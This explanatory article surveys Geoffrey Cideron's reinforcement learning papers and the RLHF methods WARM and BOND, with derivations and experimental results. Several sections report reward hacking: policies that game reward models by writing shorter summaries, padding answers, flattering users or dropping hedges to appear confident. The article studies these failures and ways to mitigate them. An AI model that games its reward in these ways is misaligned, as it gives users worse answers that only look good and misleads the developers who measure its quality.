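# Geoffrey Cideron's work on making reinforcement learning from human feedback more reliable

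## Cideron's career and how training on human feedback works

Geoffrey Cideron is a reinforcement learning researcher who has published work from Google DeepMind on training text and music generators to satisfy human preferences. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Chatbot developers use a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model, the reward model, that has learned from examples which of two answers people tend to prefer. RLHF did much to turn raw language models into usable assistants. But the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a system that trains against it for long enough usually finds answers that score well without being any better.

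Cideron helped build three methods that address this weakness or related problems. WARM, by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), merges several reward models into one. BOND trains a model to imitate the best of many samples, and Conditional Language Policy lets a single model handle many trade-offs between rewards. Cideron is a co-author of all three papers but first author of none.

The affiliations listed on Cideron's papers outline the career. *HIGhER*, by Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), came out of the Université de Lille and the French research institute Inria, with Cideron and Mathieu Seurin as equal first authors. Cideron was at the AI company InstaDeep for *QD-RL*, by Cideron, Pierrot and colleagues (2020), and in Google Research's Brain Team for *Get Back Here*, by Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023). From early 2024 the affiliation is Google DeepMind, starting with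 *WARM* and *MusicRL*, by Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024). *MusicRL* is the first of two music papers with Cideron as first author. The latest confirmed work is the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), a Google report on medical models that lists Cideron among the contributors. Cideron seems to have given no interview and published no essay or statement on AI risk or governance.

### Early papers: relabelled failures and novelty

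*HIGhER* is about an agent that almost never gets a reward. The agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid containing ten objects and receives an instruction such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". It earns a reward only by picking up a matching object. The attempt ends without a reward if the agent picks up the wrong object or takes forty steps without picking up a correct one. An untrained agent fails nearly every time, so it has little to learn from. An older technique, hindsight experience replay, addresses this problem for spatial goals. If the agent was supposed to reach one spot but ended at another, the training program records the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot. When the instructions are in words, someone has to describe what the agent did instead.

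Cideron and colleagues replaced that person with a neural network. Whenever the agent succeeds, the program stores the final scene with the instruction, and the network learns from these pairs to produce an instruction for a given scene. If the agent later picks up a green key when told to fetch a blue ball, the network outputs "fetch a green key", and the program stores a second copy of the attempt under that instruction, with a positive reward.

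Without relabelling, a standard learning algorithm (deep Q-learning) still succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With a perfect relabeller, the agent soon picked the right object 40% of the time. The learned relabeller came close to that, even though its own accuracy never passed 78%. A separate test helps explain this result. When the researchers corrupted the labels so that each attribute had a 50% chance of being wrong, the agent still did 80% as well as with perfect labels. This is probably because the environment still gives true rewards for real successes, which limits the damage from bad labels, a safeguard that RLHF lacks.

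*QD-RL* addresses misleading rewards. In its main test, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the reward is minus its distance from the goal. Heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end, so an agent that follows the reward gets stuck there. Cideron and colleagues trained twenty agents at once and kept an archive of earlier versions, recording where each had ended up. In every round, the algorithm selects agents from the archive's Pareto front, which contains those that no other agent can beat on reward or novelty without doing worse on the other. It then trains half of them for reward and half for novelty, which it computes as the average squared distance from an agent's outcome to its nearest neighbours in the archive. An agent that has reached a new corridor can therefore be selected for its novelty, and a later round may train it for reward.

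The population got to within 10 units of the goal, on average, after about 500 million simulated steps. The evolutionary methods that got equally close needed 8 to 9 billion. Agents that trained for reward alone stopped 26 units short. The population's results varied widely, though, with a standard deviation across runs of 10.1, as large as the average distance. The method also needs a person to decide in advance which feature of behaviour to judge novelty by, in this case the final position.

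These methods, known as quality-diversity search, predate *QD-RL*, and researchers have since applied them to language models. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. *EliteReplay* (2026) counters this by keeping an archive of distinct correct solutions from the original model and replaying them throughout training.

In the 2023 robotics paper *Get Back Here*, Cideron and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to copy human demonstrations, then started it from positions the demonstrations did not cover, where plain copying does badly. They added a planner that steers the arm back towards states the human had visited. One version detects unfamiliar states by how much several networks trained on the same demonstrations disagree. When the task was to put a can in a bin, and starting positions were scattered five times as widely as in the demonstrations, the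 planner raised the success rate by 20% to 30%. The paper is relevant to Cideron's later work because reward models have the same difficulty when they score text unlike anything in their training data.

### A reward for summaries that stick to the source

Summarisation models often add information that is not in the article. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried to train models not to do this. Cideron is fifth of nineteen authors, but that part of the list is alphabetical, so the position does not indicate Cideron's share of the work.

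Their reward came from a textual entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a summary follows from an article. For each finished summary, the policy (the model being trained) received the logarithm of that probability. The policy could score well by copying a sentence from the article or saying almost nothing, so the team added a second term that penalised drift from the summariser they had started with. They gave this term a weight of 10% in one version and 20% in another.

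They tested this on BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, asking three raters to judge each of 100 summaries per system. Raters judged the summary fully supported by its article in 27.3% of ratings for the ordinary supervised model, 56.6% for the version with the lighter penalty, and 39.0% for the version with the heavier penalty. They also found the lighter-penalty version's summaries more concise and better at picking out what mattered.

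The entailment classifier was far more lenient than the raters, passing 94.7% of summaries from the system that satisfied them barely more than half the time. The gap was almost as wide before reinforcement learning (63.9% against 27.3%), so it seems to come mainly from the raters' stricter standard and the classifier's blind spots, and only a little from the policy exploiting them. But the blind spots remained, and training cannot remove errors that do not affect the reward. In 28 of the 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected, the fault was a small addition such as a name or a job title, and the classifier had accepted most of the faulty summaries.

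The smallest model, with 220 million parameters and the same settings, clearly exploited the reward by learning to write summaries half as long as the reference ones, which left less to get wrong. Models of 770 million and 11 billion parameters hardly changed in length. Omission also contributed to the real improvements. Of 60 summaries whose verdict flipped during training, mostly from unsupported to supported, 27 had lost a detail. Dropping a doubtful detail may be good editing, but this kind of reward cannot distinguish good editing from exploitation.

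### RLHF step by step

Roit and colleagues took their reward model off the shelf. In RLHF, developers build one for the purpose.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they take a model that has already learned to predict web text and train it further on prompts with good answers. A policy π is a probability distribution over outputs y for each prompt x. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, π_ref, and in later steps developers measure how far the model drifts from it.

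The next step is to collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Increasingly, another language model does the marking, which is cheaper but introduces its own errors.

The developers then train the reward model r, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. The standard recipe goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, passed through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the training loss is

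loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, the difference is 1, the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the sigmoid of −1 is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in relation to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

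In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second penalises drift from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy did contributes log 10, or about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 it needs a score about 0.23 higher to offset the penalty. The policy that exactly maximises the objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A small β lets modest differences in score change behaviour drastically, while a large one keeps the policy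 near its starting point whatever the reward model outputs.

This remains ordinary practice. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes using both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to steer Google's open models away from unwanted behaviour. In July 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) described the new generation's post-training as similar, apart from an added ability to reason before answering.

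### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model is useful even without the last step. In Best-of-N sampling, which changes no parameters, the reference policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) list such ranking among the main uses of reward models, alongside selecting training data and training policies.

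Picking the best of N also moves the output distribution away from the reference policy, and the drift has a simple approximate formula:

KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation uses only how the answers rank. Each possible answer has a number u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the reference policy's answers that it outscores. For a single draw, u is uniform. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The formula is exact if there are no ties, and otherwise slightly overstates the drift. It gives about 0.64 for N = 4 and about 1.84 for N = 16.

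That is a small drawback for a large gain in score. When the reward model ranks the answers, the best of N beats a fresh single answer with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. The bigger drawback is the extra computation, since with N = 16 the model writes sixteen answers for every one it delivers. BOND is an attempt to get the benefit without that extra computation on every request.

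### Reward hacking and its causes

All of these gains are in the reward model's score. Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, occurs when the score keeps rising but the quality it was meant to measure does not. The half-length summaries are an example. Ramé and colleagues list padded answers, badly written answers and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) among the symptoms in chatbots. They trace the problem to two sources.

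One problem is distribution shift. The comparisons come from a fixed collection of answers, gathered before the policy started to change. As training proceeds, the policy's answers resemble that collection less and less, and the reward model has to score answers it has no evidence about. It may rely on features that correlated with quality in its training data but no longer do. Reward models can also give more extreme scores to unfamiliar input. If an odd kind of answer gets an undeserved high score, training produces more of it, and the policy moves further from the data.

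The other source is noise in the labels. Labellers get tired, misunderstand the task or lack the expertise to judge, and then fall back on cues like length, bullet points and politeness. Ramé and colleagues cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, whose labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and all labellers erred independently at the same rate, that figure would mean about one label in six was wrong. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, which are greater in some fields than others. For music, Cideron and colleagues found that their own team's choices matched users' in 60% of cases.

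The Bradley–Terry loss heavily penalises a reward model for disagreeing with a wrong label. If the model correctly scores the better answer 3 points higher, the loss is 0.05 with the right label and 3.05 with the label flipped, and the gradient on the scores is twenty times as large with the flipped label. A large enough network can reduce this loss by memorising the mislabelled pair, which then affects the rewards that the policy receives.

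The KL penalty only counters drift, and Ramé and colleagues point out that it can leave the policy undertrained. Fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers would keep the reward model up to date, but someone has to label new ones each time the policy changes. Training several reward models and averaging their scores reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. However, the memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of models, and the best reward models are already large.

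## Averaging reward models to resist reward hacking (WARM)

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, is meant to provide the benefits of an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, while running only one model. It averages the models' weights (the numbers adjusted during training) rather than their scores, producing a single network of the original size. Ramé and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and Cideron was the fifth of seven authors.

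### The procedure

All the reward models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained language model. The developers first train the new scoring layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen, so that a randomly initialized layer doesn't disrupt the features learned in pre-training. Every reward model then starts with a copy of this trained layer.

Ramé and colleagues then trained M reward models separately on the same comparisons, all with the Bradley–Terry loss. Averaging identical models would gain nothing, so they made the runs differ. Each run used its own data order, one of three learning rates, and a dropout rate of 5% or 10% (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training). The runs also started from one of three copies of the language model, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning. They named this use of different starting points Baklava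 because a diagram of it has the pastry's diamond shape, with paths that fan out from one pre-trained model and meet again in the average.

The last step is simple arithmetic on the final weights φ of each run:

φ_WARM = (φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M) / M

For the main experiments, the team trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. They also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single run, which would require less training, but accuracy was lower because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones were too similar to each other.

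WARM still takes M times as much compute to train as one reward model, although the training runs can proceed on separate machines without communicating. It saves compute during reinforcement learning because it runs only one network on each answer, while an ensemble of six runs six.

### Why averaged networks still work

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly. A network's output isn't linear in its weights, so the midpoint between two good sets of weights can be a bad one. Two networks can also compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated units.

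Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model are an exception, known as linear mode connectivity. If φ_1 and φ_2 are two such networks and λ is any number between 0 and 1, then

Acc( (1 − λ)·φ_1 + λ·φ_2 ) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ_1) + λ·Acc(φ_2)

where Acc is the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. In words, a blend of the two networks is at least as accurate as the same blend of their accuracies. Other researchers had found this in image classifiers, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed it for reward models. The usual explanation is that pre-training leaves the network in a broad region of good settings, and that fine-tuning doesn't take it far enough to leave. Networks trained from scratch lack the property, even if they begin with the same random weights. It is an observation rather than a theorem, and the team kept the differences between runs mild so as not to lose it.

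The blends beat the individual models only slightly. In the tests on pairs of reward models, all accuracies fell between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

The blends also performed almost exactly like ensembles of the same two models, which a short calculation explains. Let φ̄ be the average of the weights. If each run ends close to φ̄, its score for an answer is approximately

r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · (φ_i − φ̄)

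Averaging over the runs removes the last term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The average of the scores is then about equal to the score of the averaged network. WARM therefore gets the main advantage of an ensemble, which is that errors peculiar to one run partly cancel out.

### Features that only some runs learn

Ramé and colleagues also claim that weight averaging is less affected by wrong labels than an ensemble. To test this, they swapped 25% of the labels in the training data. On the swapped pairs, weight averaging reproduced the wrong label much less often than the ensemble. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs, similar or better on new pairs of the same kind, and better on summaries from other sources. One would expect these results if weight averaging memorised less.

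Their explanation uses a highly simplified reward model with two layers, whose task is to tell a label y = +1 from a label y = −1. The input contains a number of features. Feature j has its own direction z_j, at right angles to all the others, and appears in the input as y·z_j with a little noise. The first layer either detects feature j (f_j = 1) or misses it (f_j = 0), and p_j is the probability that a training run learns to detect it. The second layer learns to give each detected feature the weight z_j. The score from one run is then

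y · Σ f_j · f_j · |z_j|² = y · Σ f_j · |z_j|²

because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. An ensemble averages this score over the runs. With many runs, the average of f_j is p_j:

ensemble: y · Σ p_j · |z_j|²

Weight averaging treats each layer separately. In the averaged first layer, feature j comes through at strength p_j, and the averaged second layer multiplies it by p_j·z_j. The probability therefore enters twice:

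weight average: y · Σ p_j² · |z_j|²

Suppose that 90% of runs learn one feature, 20% learn another, and the two are equally strong. The common feature then counts 4.5 times as much as the rare one in an ensemble (0.9 against 0.2), but about 20 times as much in a weight average (0.81 against 0.04). The details that let a network memorise a particular mislabelled pair are likely to differ from run to run, so weight averaging suppresses them.

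The result assumes orthogonal features, very little noise, enough data to fit the second layer perfectly and an unlimited number of runs. With a finite number of runs M, the expected weight of a feature is p² + p(1 − p)/M, which makes the ratio in the example about 12 to 1 for six runs and 7 to 1 for two. Real language models have many more layers, and their features overlap. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the exponent would be L with L layers, which would strengthen the effect, but their corruption test supports only the direction of the effect.

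### The summarisation experiments

The experiments used TL;DR, a standard collection of Reddit posts with summaries. Variants of OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the summaries in the training data. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, chose the better summary in each pair after writing out its reasoning. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The reward models were much smaller PaLM-XXS models, and the policy was a PaLM-XS. To test the reward models on unfamiliar text, the team collected 92,000 more pairs of summaries from various PaLM-XS policies.

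They measured success with a "control" reward model and also used PaLM-L to compare summaries directly. The control model was larger than the reward models used in training and was pre-trained separately. It ranked 80.1% of the unfamiliar pairs correctly. All the win rates below come from PaLM-L.

In Best-of-N selection, summaries chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. This is a weak test, since single reward models also beat random choice comfortably. But the best single models, an ensemble of two models and WARM with M = 2 all won less than half the time against WARM with M = 6.

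Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can move far from the summaries the reward models were trained on. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with M = 6 beat its supervised starting point 99.8% of the time. It also won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The second figure is better evidence for WARM, since reinforcement learning with any of the reward models improved on the starting point.

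In longer training, the control reward rose and then collapsed, the typical sign of reward hacking. Averaging more models delayed the collapse. It came later with M = 10 than with M = 6, but the peak was no higher, perhaps because the four extra models were the least accurate of the ten. WARM also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, so the policy could drift further before the rewards became unreliable.

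The main weakness of this evidence is that PaLM-L both supplied the training labels and judged which policy had won. If it favours longer summaries, for example, the experiment counts length as quality. Ramé and colleagues defend the choice by citing earlier research in which this kind of AI labelling performed about as well as human labelling. Still, they measured how well a policy does by PaLM-L's standards when it trains on small reward models that imperfectly copy those standards. That is a fair test of one kind of reward hacking, but it can't detect errors in PaLM-L's own judgment.

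The comparison with ensembles is also limited. To save computation, the team ran ensembles only with M = 2. WARM did better at that size, with a higher control reward and a later collapse, but the experiments don't show how an ensemble of six would compare with WARM's six. The team also picked the members of the average by their accuracy on the same 92,000 pairs they used to report accuracy, which inflates those figures. This matters less for the 79.4%, because they picked the single reward model in the same way. All the experiments used one task, with short outputs and small models.

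### Biases that every reward model shares

Averaging can only remove errors that differ between runs. For example, Ramé and colleagues note that if every reward model mostly rewards summary length, their average will too.

The paper's formula suggests that the problem could be worse than that. Suppose every run learns to reward length (p = 1), while 70% of runs learn a subtler and more genuine sign of quality. In an ensemble, length counts 1.4 times as much as the genuine feature, but in a weight average it counts twice as much (1 against 0.49). Weight averaging squares the share of runs that learn a feature, so it penalises whatever is hard to learn, whether or not it is noise. The paper likens features that all runs learn to causal features, which hold up across different datasets. But WARM's runs all use the same dataset, so they can easily all learn the same flaw in it.

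Researchers had documented a similar limit in ordinary ensembles before WARM. In 2023 Coste and colleagues showed that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two of their cautious scoring rules, one that takes the lowest score any member gives and one that lowers the reward when members disagree. Later in 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary of that work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training, but all members still missed some of the same failures.

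This finding points to a limitation of WARM. Averaging the weights only works if the reward models share their pre-training, so WARM can't benefit from differences in pre-training, which are the most useful kind of diversity. An ensemble doesn't have this restriction and can combine reward models built on entirely different language models.

WARM also provides no measure of how much its member models disagree, because the merged network outputs only one score. Disagreement can be a useful sign that an answer is unlike anything in the training data. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that plain averaging often does as well as rules that take disagreement into account.

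Afrin and Shihab show mathematically why such rules can't solve the problem of shared bias. They split each reward model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u that is its own. For J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

Adding models shrinks only the part of the average error that the models don't share, and the shared part doesn't affect how much they disagree. Averaging six models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces error about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never do better than two independent models would. No statistic computed from the scores can recover the shared error, because a set of reward models that all overrate an answer by one point produces the same scores as a set that correctly rates a better answer. Detecting it requires an outside measure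 of quality. The analysis concerns averaged scores, so it applies to WARM only as far as a weight average behaves like an ensemble. The paper cites WARM but doesn't test it.

### Tests and alternatives since 2024

Other groups have cited WARM more often than they have tested it directly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested it in *Alignment Tampering* and found that averaging failed to stop training from amplifying a bias that the reward models shared. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) also used WARM, with six averaged models, as a baseline for another method.

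Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared weight averaging with ensembles in a different setting. They repeated the whole RLHF process four times, each time collecting comparisons on the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model. They then combined the reward models from successive rounds by averaging either their weights or their scores. The reward models had only 70 or 160 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The two methods showed no significant difference, except when the policy had drifted a moderate distance. This supports weight averaging as a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute, but gives little reason to think it is better. The experiment isn't quite a test of WARM, because the reward models had learned from different data. Pooling the comparisons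 from all the rounds improved the results much more than either way of combining the reward models.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address distribution shift directly by retraining the reward model as the policy changes, without new labels. They give more weight to old comparisons whose answers the policy is now more likely to write, so that training emphasizes the kind of text the reward model will have to score. On TL;DR, with a one-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model as judge, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with their method.

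But much of that gain may come from another change in the method, which measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. With one run of each, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new KL penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues mention that their method could be combined with WARM, but they did not compare the two.

Current reward models still share weaknesses that are easy to find. *HARVE* (2026), which does not test WARM, tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit them. On average, the models ranked the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, depending on the model. Every model had at least one weak spot, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones. Removing an answer's hedging was one of the most effective exploits, and one model ranked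 the properly hedged answer higher only 21% of the time.

A developer who knows about a bias can try to correct it directly, for instance by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can push the policy towards a different bias. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway.

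Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and answer length would have seen a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward and then measuring several biases in its answers, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

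## Training a model to imitate the best of many samples (BOND)

WARM improves only the reward model, whereas BOND, short for Best-of-N distillation, takes the reward model as given and changes what the policy is trained to do. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to write in a single attempt the kind of answer that Best-of-N sampling would select. Cideron is tenth of the paper's twenty authors, all from Google DeepMind. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) added benchmark results in the revised version they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

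### The distribution to imitate

Let p(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers to a prompt that score no better than the answer y. For y to win, the reference policy has to produce it in one of the N draws, and the other N − 1 draws must all score no better. If there are no ties, the probability that Best-of-N delivers y is

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · N · p(y)^(N−1)

With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the reference policy's outputs becomes about 2.9 times as likely (4 × 0.9³). A median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at the tenth percentile becomes 1/250 as likely. No answer can become more than N times as likely, however high its score.

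Ties can occur in real text because the same answer can come up twice. The exact formula then replaces N with a correction factor between 1 and N. Sessa and colleagues found that the correction mattered little in practice and left it out of the training reward.

Best-of-N also turns out to be the solution of an ordinary RLHF problem, where the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the reward is log p(y) and the KL strength β is 1/(N − 1), the multiplier is

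e^((N−1)·log p(y)) = p(y)^(N−1)

which gives the Best-of-N distribution. N therefore sets the strength of the penalty: β is 1/3 for N = 4 and 1/15 for N = 16.

In this version of the problem, only the ranking produced by the reward model's scores matters, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale changes nothing. The logarithm also makes training push harder against bad answers than towards outstanding ones. Moving from the first percentile to the median adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only log 2, or about 0.7.

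### Matching the distribution

The training program estimates p(y) by drawing some answers from the reference policy and computing the fraction that score no better than y. Errors in this estimate distort p^(N−1) more as N grows. With sixteen draws, an answer whose true p is 0.9 will often get an estimate of 14/16 or 15/16. Using 15/16 instead of 14/16 makes p^(N−1) 23% larger when N = 4 and almost three times as large when N = 16.

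Training then moves the policy towards the target, and the distance between them can be measured in two ways. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the best-of-N answers. To reduce it, BOND draws N answers from the reference policy, keeps the best and fine-tunes the policy on it, much as in supervised learning. The backward KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own answers, and reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning with log p as the reward.

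The two directions punish different mistakes. Suppose the winners are half of kind A and half of kind B. A policy that writes only A has a backward KL of just 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it never writes B. A policy that divides its output equally between A, B and a bad kind C has a forward KL of only 0.41, but its backward KL is infinite. Forward KL alone can leave a policy too spread out, and backward KL alone can make it collapse onto a few answers. Sessa and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two, the Jeffreys divergence:

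(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

They tested three weights on XSum, the BBC summarisation task that Roit and colleagues used, with an entailment classifier from that work as the reward. The policy was a T5, an older Google language model. With w = 0.5, training reduced both divergences, and the policy's answers ranked about as high as with backward KL alone and higher than with forward KL alone. The pattern was the same for N = 4, 8 and 16.

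### Repeated Best-of-2

A large N takes a lot of compute, because the forward part of the training needs N answers per prompt. N is also hard to choose, because too small an N limits the improvement and too large an N leads to over-optimisation.

Sessa and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating a small step. They keep an anchor policy, which starts as a copy of the reference policy, and train the policy to imitate the anchor's Best-of-2. The improved policy then becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats. If a single answer from the reference policy falls below some rank with probability u, the better of two answers does so with probability u². If imitation is perfect in every round, the probability is u⁴ after two rounds and u¹⁶ after four, exactly as for Best-of-16.

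On XSum, runs with a fixed N stopped improving, and those with the smallest N stopped first. Runs with a moving anchor, which removes the need to choose N in advance, kept gaining reward. But for the same drift from the reference policy, both kinds of run had about the same reward.

J-BOND is the practical version of the algorithm. The J stands for Jeffreys. For each prompt, a training step works like this:

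1. The policy writes one answer, the anchor writes two, and the reward model scores all three.
2. The policy trains on the better of the anchor's answers (the forward part).
3. The policy's own answer earns a reward of −log 16, about −2.8, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. The program subtracts log(π/π_anchor), the penalty for drifting from the anchor, and adjusts the answer's probability accordingly (the backward part).
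4. The anchor's weights move slightly towards the policy's: θ_anchor ← (1 − η)·θ_anchor + η·θ.

The log 16 penalty for losing to both anchor answers replaces log p, because two anchors are too few to estimate it. A median answer loses to both with probability 0.25, so its expected penalty is 0.25 × log 16 = log 2, which matches the ideal reward of log 0.5, or −log 2. At the tenth percentile, the expected penalty is 2.25, close to the ideal 2.30. The two diverge for the very worst answers, because −log p has no upper limit and the penalty stops at 2.8. Sessa and colleagues also tried a separate reward for answers that beat one anchor and lost to the other, but saw no gain.

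The last step makes the anchor a running average of the policy's recent weights. With η = 0.02, the anchor lags the policy by roughly 50 steps. Sessa and colleagues compared this with replacing the anchor every 50 steps on Gemma 7B, an open Google language model with seven billion parameters. Reward rose equally fast, but the policy with the averaged anchor drifted much less.

### Results on Gemma

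The main comparison was with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the usual reward minus a KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on conversational prompts, running REINFORCE with the penalty weight β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and its results depended heavily on β. J-BOND's reward rose throughout training, and for the same drift it was higher than in any of the four REINFORCE runs.

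J-BOND's drift grew linearly, as expected from the formula for Best-of-N, in which each doubling of N adds about log 2 to the KL divergence once N is large. The number of training steps takes over the role of β, so someone still has to choose when to stop, as well as how fast the anchor moves. On the smaller Gemma 2B, a faster anchor made reward rise faster, and an extra KL penalty towards the anchor slowed the drift and could improve the trade-off.

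The 2025 version compares the best checkpoints from each method on tests outside the training objective. The last three rows show how Google's Gemini model rated their answers against those of three Mistral models, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science), % | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems), % | 45.4 | 54.2 |
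| MATH (competition maths), % | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning), % | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Sessa and colleagues call these gains consistent and significant, but they give no error bars, and picking the best checkpoints inflates the scores of both methods. The largest gain is in school maths, although the training aimed to improve conversation, where the differences are tiny. Perhaps the J-BOND policy kept more of its earlier abilities because training changed it less, but the experiments don't test this.

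### Other ways to imitate Best-of-N

Two other teams worked on the same idea at about the same time. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use the same target distribution but only the backward KL, with N fixed in advance. They estimate p before training, from a few hundred reference answers per prompt, and found that the estimates stopped changing after about 250 answers. Estimating p this way is practical for the 5,000 prompts in their first experiment, but Sessa and colleagues consider it prohibitive for millions.

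Amini and colleagues tested their method on summarisation with N = 100, scoring the summaries with a second, larger reward model. Their method beat ordinary RLHF when the policies sampled conservatively (at low temperature) and did about as well at higher temperatures. Actual Best-of-N sampling scored higher than every method that imitated it. For one Reddit post shown as an example, the supervised model's summary scored 3.1, ordinary RLHF's 4.6, their method's 6.8 and the Best-of-N winner 9.2. This is only one post, but the order matches the averages.

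Sessa and colleagues report a better trade-off for J-BOND than for this method, with N ranging from 4 to 512. But they tested the method with J-BOND's two-answer penalty instead of the careful estimate of p, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) train on both the best and the worst of N answers. One part of their loss makes the best answer more likely, and the other widens the gap between the best and the worst. In Amini and colleagues' tests, the method performed well only at low temperatures.

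Gui and colleagues also give the strongest theoretical reason to imitate Best-of-N. They worked out which policy wins most often against the reference policy at a given KL divergence, and Best-of-N wins almost as often. At the KL divergence of Best-of-4, the optimal policy has a win rate of 80.4% by their formula, compared with 80% for Best-of-4.

The moving anchor also adds computation. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2025) call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" and propose a more efficient method based on BOND's connection to self-play, in which a model trains against itself. J-BOND already reduces the sampling to three answers per prompt, one more than REINFORCE used in the Gemma comparison.

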